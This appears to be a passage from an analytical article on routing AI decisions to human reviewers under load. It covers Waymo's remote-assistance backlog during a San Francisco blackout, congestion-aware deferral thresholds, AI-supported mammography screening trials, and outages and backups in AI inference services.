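Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the reply. The worker gives advice but does not steer the car. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo put the average response time at "a matter of seconds". Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

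The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. According to the company's filing, the first few hours were largely trouble-free. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), starts earlier and ends later. It reports that firefighters sent to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Another Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., delaying it by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Immobilised Waymos also held up city buses and trams, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents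 involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number was much higher because staff had more urgent work than keeping records. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, which did not free the cars that were already stuck.

A second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders, failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, in one case for most of 53 minutes. The blackout had also raised emergency calls to the city by about 40%, so dispatchers had less time than usual to wait.

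City officials have said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, repeats that figure in its account of a March 2026 hearing. The figure appears to count stops, not cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes by the 829 cars, including some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in heavy traffic. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times.

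### Why the queue overflowed

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo has since blamed the number of requests, but the number alone is a slightly puzzling explanation. If the 7,000 requests had taken a minute each and been spread evenly over the 11 hours, they would have kept only about 11 people busy. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or reached only some of the staff, who also serve other cities and may answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle.

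The workload could also rise without an increase in requests. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests in normal driving before anyone answers. If workers usually have to answer one request in ten, and the cars then meet a situation in which they wait for an answer every time, the workload rises tenfold.

The order of replies may have mattered too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has seen companies in the field manage such requests badly when there are too many to handle at once. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting and assignment can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the car at the back of a jam first would achieve nothing. He was speculating, as Waymo had not yet explained what happened.

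Nobody outside Waymo can settle the matter. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which opposes the expansion of robotaxis, points out that Waymo has not disclosed how many requests there were, how long replies took or how many cars stalled while waiting for a reply. This is normal in the industry, and all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need human help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

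Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's managers told the hearing they had delayed suspending service because they wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

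Waymo also says that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but that was weak evidence that they would work in a large one. A team at 75% utilisation can absorb a third more work before its backlog starts to grow without limit, so it can have a good record in small outages and still be overwhelmed by a large one.

### What the software change gives up

Waymo can now tell its cars when a region has lost power. Cars at dark traffic lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo director quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company says this makes the cars drive more decisively. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark signals.

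This remedy is efficient for this kind of surge because many cars were referring much the same question, and one person can now answer it for all of them by confirming that the power is out.

But a person looking at a particular intersection might also notice a police officer directing traffic by hand, as happened at some junctions during the blackout. Treating the dark signal as a four-way stop could be wrong there. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall, in the form of a software update, for how its cars respond to manual traffic control. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Nothing published connects that collision with the blackout update, but it shows that the cars still had trouble at intersections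 under manual control.

How much the change reduces safety depends on how often remote workers stop a car from crossing when it shouldn't. If they prevent one dangerous crossing in every 1,000 requests, dropping 5,000 requests in an evening would lead to about five dangerous crossings. If they prevent one in a million, it would probably lead to none. Waymo has not published the rate. Remote workers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The unknown loss in safety has to be weighed against the harms of waiting, including the delayed ambulance. The change may well be an improvement, but there isn't enough public evidence to show that it is.

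An instruction to the fleet also replaces many separate judgements with one, so a mistake affects every car in the region at once, rather than only the car that a remote worker was guiding through an intersection.

### Remedies for a surge

Most remedies don't remove the excess work, so an operator has to choose who waits and which cases go without review. In the insurer's ten-hour storm, 4,500 referred claims arrive and the usual team can review 3,200. The outcomes would be roughly these:

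| Remedy | Claims waiting after ten hours | Claims decided without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 0 |
| Urgent claims first | 1,300, none of them urgent | 0 |
| Four extra reviewers | 500 | 0 |
| One-hour limit, then a default decision | 320 | 980 |
| Threshold lowered to match capacity | Few | 1,300 |

**Priority queues** help if the operator can tell which cases are urgent and those cases are a small share of the total. The queues do not shorten the backlog, so less urgent cases wait longer. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system, but it has published no results.

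**Reserve staff** have a disproportionately large effect on the backlog. Four extra reviewers raise the insurer's capacity by only a quarter, but they cut the storm's backlog from 1,300 claims to 500 and the time to clear it from 65 hours to five. The backlog clears faster because the larger team can review 100 more claims an hour than it receives on a normal day. The drawback is that a quarter of the team's capacity is idle most of the time.

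Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo already has four remote centres that can take over from each other, which protects it if one fails but helps much less when a surge fills all four. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more people, move work between centres or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the number of cars directly limits demand for remote help, whereas an insurer can't limit the number of claims in a storm.

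**Time limits** guarantee an answer, but a default then decides many cases. With a one-hour limit, the insurer might pay small claims automatically and send other customers a date for a decision. Once 320 claims are waiting, a new one will reach its limit, so the system can apply the default at once instead of making the customer wait an hour. From then on, 29% of referred claims would get the default, and the insurer should measure the default's error rate on them as it would for any other fallback. Waymo's cars also had a default, which was to stand still until someone replied. Apart from whether stopping is safe, this default had no time limit, so stopped cars accumulated.

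**Thresholds that move with load** have the best evidence so far, nearly all of it from theory and simulation. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system that sends doubtful answers to a queue of experts. It pays for each wrong answer, each review and each period that a case spends waiting. They prove that the best policy refers a case when:

P(model right) < 1 − M/C

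C is the cost of an error, and M is the cost of the review plus the expected future cost of lengthening the queue. This is Chow's rule with a congestion term added, so the threshold depends on the backlog.

The effect can be large. Suppose an error costs the insurer £100, a review costs £10 and always finds the error, and each hour that a claim waits costs 20p. In a quiet hour the threshold is about 0.90. Referring one more claim at the start of the storm makes the queue one claim longer for the 75 working hours until the backlog clears, which adds £15 in waiting costs. M rises to £25 and the threshold falls to 0.75. When 15 hours of backlog remain, the threshold is back up to 0.87.

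Saketos and colleagues tested a version that learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level, using only labels from completed reviews. Until it has enough labels, it assumes the model is less accurate than it appears and refers more cases. In a test with 50,000 medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts finished each case before the next arrived, but it was essential to keeping costs low when they fell behind. The study assumes that experts are always right.

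Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied the same problem for social media posts. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected harm from relying on the AI's decision outweighs the delay that review would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. They also point out that a fixed threshold wastes capacity in quiet periods, when reviewers could be catching errors among posts that normally pass unchecked. An operator should therefore raise the threshold when the queue is short and lower it when the queue is long.

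Neither study covers the most worrying kind of surge, in which the model becomes less accurate at a given confidence level. Saketos and colleagues assume that accuracy at each level is fixed, and Lykouris and Weng make a similar assumption for each type of post. In the insurer's storm, referrals rise because the claims are unfamiliar, so a score of 0.80 may no longer indicate the same accuracy. To stay within capacity, the insurer would have to accept another 130 claims an hour unchecked. If 15% of them were wrong, that would add about 20 unreviewed errors an hour to the usual 14. It would be safer to lower the threshold only for familiar kinds of claim and keep the reviewers for the storm damage, provided the system can tell them apart.

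**Stress tests** can show in advance how these measures work together. The insurer could replay a normal day's claims, push every claim of one type below the threshold at once, and record how long the backlog takes to clear and how many claims receive the default. It should also test the telephone lines under heavy demand, since customers with delayed claims will call. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with tabletop exercises and, where a city wants them, road tests. It also asked for the requirements to become stricter as fleets grow.

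## Evidence from breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence on referring doubtful cases than the replayed decisions, simulations and small experiments that make up much of the research. Large public programmes have tried AI on hundreds of thousands of women, and one trial then waited two years to see who developed cancer.

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers can compare new methods with this double reading. Biopsies show which of the recalled women have cancer. Missed cancers come to light later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some interval cancers grew after the screening, but 20% to 30% show highly suspicious signs when radiologists look back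 at the earlier mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected about 70% to 72% of cancers, despite double reading.

Studies of breast cancer screening have to include many women because cancer is rare among those screened. Screening finds roughly six cancers per 1,000 women, and fewer than two per 1,000 appear between that screening and the next.

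### Risk scores and confidence scores

A risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, while a confidence score estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right. For a yes-or-no question, the two are closely linked. If a calibrated model estimates a 2% risk and answers "normal", its confidence in that answer is 98%. Its confidence is also 98% if it estimates a 98% risk and answers "cancer".

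When cancer is rare, a model's high confidence that an exam is normal can be a poor reason to leave it unread. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a model that calls every mammogram normal is right 99.4% of the time but finds no cancers. If an exam has a 5% risk of cancer, "normal" is 95% likely to be right, but the woman is about eight times as likely as average to have cancer, so a radiologist should read the exam.

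A risk score may not be a probability either. Transpara, a commercial system used in two of the trials below, scores exams from 1 to 10, and its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of exams fall at each level. A score of 10 therefore means that the system ranks an exam in roughly the most suspicious tenth. In early results from one trial, screening found cancer in only 7% of the women with that score.

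### Replaying past screening decisions

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, put two thresholds on a single risk score. The AI classifies exams below the lower threshold as normal. It classifies exams above the upper threshold as suspicious, a step they call the safety net. A radiologist decides the exams in between. The system therefore uses very low and very high risk scores as signs of confidence.

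They set the thresholds on one group of German exams and tested them on 82,851 others from two different sites, weighted to match the real share of cancers:

| | Cancers found (sensitivity) | Healthy women cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on confident exams, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combination did better than the average radiologist on both measures, even though the AI alone did worse on both. It also correctly cleared 63% of exams without a radiologist. With thresholds that required more confidence to label an exam normal and less to label it suspicious, the combination found 93.3% of cancers, but specificity fell to 91.0% and the AI cleared only 44.5% of exams.

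The test data included only cancers that screening had detected, so the study could not count those that both readers had missed, and double reading scores 100% by this measure. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision by the AI. Vara, the company behind the system, funded the work.

CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns where the AI should decide by comparing it with clinicians. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call its input a confidence score, but the number runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), which makes it a risk score. The method works like this:

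1. For each past case, collect the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true answer from a biopsy or later follow-up.
2. Estimate how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the score.
3. Compare the two to get an "advantage function", which shows where the AI does better.
4. For a new case, accept the AI's decision where it has the advantage, and defer to a clinician elsewhere.

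The AI tends to do better at the two ends of the scale and clinicians in the middle. CoDoC uses the same idea as learning to defer, but it leaves the original model unchanged and needs no images. Its only input for each case is a single score, so if two kinds of exam receive the same score and clinicians are good at only one of them, CoDoC handles both the same way.

On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers, and clinicians had about two thirds fewer cases to read. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred training cases are typically enough. But an ordinary sample of 300 screening exams would contain only about two cancers, so a programme would have to add known cancers and correct for their higher proportion in the training set.

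A Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues comes closest to using a true confidence score. The study's AI produced a risk score and a separate measure of uncertainty for each of 41,469 past exams, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam, whatever its risk score. Otherwise, the risk score alone determined whether to recall the woman.

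The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, calculated from the AI's estimated probabilities that the most suspicious region was malignant (p) or harmless (1 − p). Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.20 when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Exams with clear cancers could therefore be classed as certain, as could exams with clearly healthy tissue. Cancer was about as common among the certain exams (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), so a "certain" classification did not mean that an exam was low-risk.

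The researchers chose their thresholds on half the data and tested them on the rest. Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the exams. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and the recall rate was about 24 per 1,000 with both methods. The AI's AUROC for telling cancers from healthy exams was 0.96 for its certain predictions and 0.87 for its uncertain ones.

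A simpler scheme, which ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists the exams with the highest risk scores, required them to read 91% of exams for similar results. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the entropy measure. Using two thresholds on the risk score, as in Leibig and colleagues' design, would be a fairer comparison because it also lets the AI decide the lowest-risk and highest-risk exams. Entropy is itself calculated from an estimated risk, so it is still unclear how much a separate uncertainty measure adds. The test half also contained only about 180 cancers.

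All three studies combine the AI's answers with decisions radiologists had made without it. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians gives reason to doubt that they would decide the same way in the new system.

### Trials in working programmes

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how a later version of Vara's system performed in live use. The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every exam. The AI tagged 57% of exams as normal, and its safety net raised an alert only if a radiologist had judged an exam harmless that the AI rated highly suspicious.

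Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled women at about the same rate in both groups. These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software. Some used it for exams tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it.

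MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read each exam with a Transpara risk score of 1 to 9, and two read each exam with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them.

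Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the two groups had almost the same number of false positives (772 with AI and 765 without).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

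Before the trial began, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI method would count as no worse than double reading only if the trial ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times as high. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.18, just within the margin. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported "significant decreases" in interval cancers, which these figures do not support.

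Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers may be ones that the next round of screening would have caught, and finding them earlier could help those women, but some may be overdiagnosis. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some cases never would.

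MASAI also had a working fallback. When the AI software failed on 342 exams, well under 1% of the AI group, radiologists read them in the standard way. If the AI failed for a whole day, standard double reading would require about 80% more readings than AI-supported reading, and a programme that had cut staff to match the lighter workload would quickly fall behind.

### Leaving low-risk exams unread

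The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and tested a method that removed radiologists from most exams. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with standard double reading on exams from the same 31,301 women. Transpara classified exams with a risk score of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

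The AI method cut radiologists' readings by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But recall rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%). That entire interval is above the 5% margin given in OncoDaily's article of the same title, so the method clearly failed the test on recall. It recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. Recall may not always rise with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that recalls fell by about a fifth in Denmark's national programme with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000.

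The 19,917 unread exams in Córdoba included 11 cancers that standard reading had found. Radiologists made nearly 40,000 readings to find them, or about 3,600 per cancer. The yield was similarly low in MASAI, where radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 exams with scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 readings (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). At the 50 exams an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, finding each of those six cancers took about 100 hours of a radiologist's time. The risk score doesn't measure whether that time would save more lives elsewhere, so the health service has to decide.

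The same threshold also covered different shares of exams in the two places. With the same version of the software, 76% of exams scored 1 to 7 in the Swedish interim data and 64% did in Córdoba. The women's ages and the imaging equipment differed, and either could explain the difference. A programme that planned its staffing on the Swedish figure would have 50% more exams scoring above 7 to read if its own figure matched Córdoba's.

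Radiologists also recall women for symptoms they have reported, such as a lump. These accounted for 15% of recalls in MASAI's AI group, so a programme that leaves exams unread by radiologists needs another way to act on them. The Córdoba researchers, quoted in Radiology Business's *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI in place before any programme adopts their method.

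AITIC can't show whether the AI method raised or lowered the number of interval cancers, because both methods were applied to every woman's exam and no group had only the AI method.

### Routing or marking?

These systems route exams by deciding how many radiologists read each one. They also help radiologists read the exams by marking suspicious areas or showing the risk score. Routing accounts for the saved readings, and the extra cancers detected seem to come mostly from the help with reading.

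| | PRAIM | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who read a low-risk exam | Two | One | None |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.7, 6.7 | 5.0, 6.4 | 6.3, 7.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, without and with AI | 38, 37 | 19, 21 | 48, 55 |

Cancer detection rose by 1.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 in all three studies, although one study used no routing and another left most exams unread.

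In AITIC, the AI method found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 24 that standard reading found. Of those 24, 11 were in the unread exams and 13 were in exams that radiologists had read with AI support. Routing therefore lost 11 cancers, while supported reading gained a net 41. The AI's marks may not account for all of that gain. Two pairs of radiologists would disagree about some exams even without the marks, and radiologists may detect more cancers when cancers are more common in the queue. About 2% of the exams they read with AI support contained a cancer they detected, three times the usual share.

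PRAIM supports the same conclusion. Safety-net alerts led radiologists to 204 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say these would otherwise have been missed, though a second reader might have caught some. They also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recall would have been 15% lower. This routing would have reduced radiologists' work and spared healthy women further tests, but it would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those exams.

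The cause of MASAI's result is harder to isolate. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that single reading finds 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 than double reading, so routing alone should have lowered detection slightly. Detection rose instead, but the radiologists had several kinds of help at once. They saw marks and risk scores, and were told to recall the 1% of exams with the highest scores unless these were obvious false alarms. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert on high-risk exams and less ready to recall women with low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgement, and recalled only 39% of that top group.

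*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier test of AI support without routing in the Córdoba programme. According to Hernström and colleagues' summary, the detection rate on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. That rise of 2.4 per 1,000 is larger than the 1.6 AITIC measured on such mammograms, although a comparison with earlier years is weaker evidence. A trial could separate the effects of routing and marks by randomising women to four groups (routing only, marks only, both or neither), but none of these studies did so.

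### How far this carries over to language models

Operators of language models can more safely copy the designs of these trials than expect similar results. A screening AI answers one yes-or-no question about standardised images, and its developers trained it on many thousands of cases with known outcomes. A language model may be given a different kind of question each time and can be wrong in many ways, and often the only confidence score available is the one it states itself.

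Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed trials of doctors working with AI and found clear benefits in detection tasks such as mammography and colonoscopy, but only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One trial is weak evidence. GPT-4 is also a very old model, but a better one would not have helped those doctors much if they had kept ignoring its correct answers.

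The screening evidence applies most closely to narrow, repeated decisions. Suppose six in 1,000 of the insurer's claims are fraudulent. The answer "not fraud" would almost always be right, as "no cancer" is for mammograms, so the insurer should route claims by their fraud risk and value rather than by the model's confidence in its answer. It could also copy the safety net by letting staff decide first and showing the model's warning only when they are about to pay a claim that the model rates highly suspicious.

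A trial of such a system could be much smaller than MASAI. The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of bad outcomes, and MASAI had about 175 interval cancers among 105,934 women. At a selective error of 2%, the insurer would see 175 errors in fewer than 9,000 accepted claims. However, the insurer would need an answer sooner. MASAI's main result was published almost five years after the first woman joined, and an insurer would probably replace its language model several times in that period.

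The insurer would also need its random audits to find the errors. Doctors usually find a missed cancer eventually because the patient falls ill, but an overpaid customer has no reason to complain.

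## How AI services go down, and whether backups go down with them

Thresholds and reviewers deal with answers that may be wrong. If the model returns no answer, the insurer needs another way to decide the claim, usually a backup. Some faults take down both the first service and the backup, so how much the backup helps depends on why the first service failed.

### Measuring availability

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A service with 99.5% availability is down for 43.8 hours a year. Some operators count requests instead of hours. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study of Microsoft's systems, divides successful requests by all valid ones, excluding problems on the customer's side.

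The two measures can differ a lot. If all the insurer's claims arrive evenly over a ten-hour workday, a one-hour outage at noon leaves that day's availability at 95.8% by the clock but 90% by requests. The same outage at 3 a.m., when no claims arrive, leaves it at 95.8% by the clock and 100% by requests.

Most requests also need several services to work at once. Suppose the insurer's system needs a login service, a document store, a model and a scorer, each available 99.5% of the time and failing independently. All four are up together only 98.0% of the time, so the system is down for 174 hours a year, compared with 44 for each service alone.

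### How requests fail

Web services report failures with numbered codes. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded the main code in each of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025:

| Code | Meaning | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | The server hit an internal fault | 74% |
| 408 | The request took too long | 10% |
| 503 | The service is unavailable | 9% |
| 429 | The customer has sent too many requests | 3% |
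| Others | | 4% |

The researchers think the large share of 500 errors is a sign of gaps in monitoring, which let requests go to machines that could not serve them.

These codes can be misleading. In one of the study's cases, the front end reported a timeout on long requests that the model then completed. The engineers' fixes included streaming, which sends an answer piece by piece to keep the connection active. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month.

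A 429 code normally means that a customer is sending requests too fast, but it can also appear when the customer has done nothing wrong. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 its systems incorrectly rejected requests from Codex, its coding tool, with this code. Users also complained of a "429 overloaded" error when several Claude models failed for nearly three and a half hours on 24 August, according to The Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*. Customers therefore can't tell from the code alone whether to send fewer requests or use another service.

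People can also lose access to a model that is running normally. On 21 July 2026, unintended maintenance on a database stopped some people from logging in to OpenAI's products, once for about 22 minutes and once for about 10. OpenAI (2026) says that people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and that the outage did not directly affect the models or the answers they sent to other companies' software. An automatic test that sent the model a question every minute would probably not have detected the problem. An insurer whose software calls the model directly might not have noticed the outage, but if its reviewers work in ChatGPT, some of them could have been unable to log in.

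### Answers that get worse without an error

A service may also answer every request on time, with no error code, and give worse answers than usual. An availability figure counts these answers as successes.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the severe incidents they analysed, the model ran without an error but its output was invalid. Most of these cases involved low-quality or irrelevant answers. The rest involved faulty content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests. A faulty graphics processor may also cause invalid output by producing gibberish instead of stopping.

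In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks while the service kept responding. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Monitors that check for errors and delays tend to miss such faults. People, usually engineers or customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues counted, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview at the time, so detection has probably improved since.

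Small faults are particularly hard for a customer to find. Suppose one bad server handles 5% of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims and gets half of them wrong instead of a tenth. That adds 200 errors a day, but overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer would need about 1,500 claims with known answers. The provider could find the fault much faster by comparing its servers, which the insurer can't see.

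A backup that switches on only after an error will not switch on when quality drops. A second model is also an unreliable check on the first, because models often make the same mistakes.

### Causes and repairs at Microsoft

Ranganathan and colleagues sorted the 156 severe incidents by cause. Most began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests on graphics processors.

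| Cause | Incidents | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted capacity, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Bad machines, wrong deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong technical information attached to requests |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faulty rollouts, badly set alerts |

Automatic monitoring detected 115 of the incidents, or 74%, before customers reported them. In nearly half of all cases (75), engineers only watched, typically because the fault was passing or the system repaired itself. They changed code or settings in 44 cases, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14 and deleted a deployment in one. They moved traffic to a healthy region or endpoint (the address at which customers reach a particular deployment of a model) in only seven, or 4.5%. Chen and colleagues found that failover accounted for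 an even lower share of repairs, 2.7%, in Microsoft's earlier incidents.

These low figures are weak evidence against failover because Ranganathan and colleagues counted only the first action that worked in each incident, and a fault that automatic failover fixed at once may never have become a severe incident. Their other results suggest a backup could often have helped. Of the 156 incidents, 150 affected a single endpoint, so most customers with access to a second one could probably have used it. Mitigation was also slow, taking more than about 32 hours for a quarter of April's incidents and more than 49 hours for a quarter of May's, though many of these incidents may have raised the error rate without stopping the service.

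In Chen and colleagues' study, configuration problems caused 24.5% of the severe incidents and operator mistakes caused another 12.7%. Identical copies may offer less protection against these failures, because a wrong setting may reach every copy.

### Two outages in July 2026

OpenAI's accounts of two outages in one week show how a fault can spread past a backup.

The first outage, on 23 July, began with routine network maintenance at an infrastructure provider (OpenAI, 2026). The provider's maintenance system mistakenly included extra network devices, some of which carried traffic into and out of its regions (groups of data centres in one area). It then removed the routes that directed this traffic. From 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, requests between OpenAI's services failed or timed out, and some people could not use ChatGPT, Codex or the API for other companies' software.

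About an hour later, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region. The provider undid the change, and by about 11:26 a.m. the region's connections were working again. Then the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with requests, started dropping traffic in other regions. OpenAI does not say what set it off. A sudden shift or return of legitimate traffic may have, since it can look like an attack. Everything was working again by 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the first errors.

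A backup in another region would have helped with only part of this outage, because the original fault also disrupted traffic between regions and the second wave hit regions beyond the first.

According to OpenAI (2026), the outage of 25 July started with one of its own configuration updates, which changed request routing in a way that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins and everything that depended on them failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API. Engineers restored the old configuration after 51 minutes and tried to block the new one. But a separate bug in the deployment system made the block fail, and an automatic process reinstalled the bad configuration, causing a second disruption that lasted 34 minutes.

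Extra servers would not have helped here if they had received the same update. OpenAI's planned remedies include checking that each configuration works with the service versions that must support it, and monitoring changes for longer before they reach all users. The second remedy keeps some servers on the old settings while engineers test the new ones, which makes the servers a little more independent of each other.

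In both outages, automation caused a second disruption. The same thing happened on 21 July, when the login database restarted automatically. In another incident, OpenAI found that a circuit breaker, a safeguard that holds back automatic changes, had let them queue up. When the breaker released them, they ran at the same time and took several inference engines out of service together.

Maintenance triggered three outages in five days, on 19, 21 and 23 July. In the first, cloud maintenance cut capacity in one region, and OpenAI (2026) restored service in under an hour by redirecting traffic elsewhere. OpenAI did not name the providers.

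The widest of these shared faults left all of OpenAI's services badly degraded or unavailable for over four hours on 11 December 2024, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). Engineers had installed new monitoring software across the company's servers, and it overloaded the system that manages those servers.

### What independence is worth

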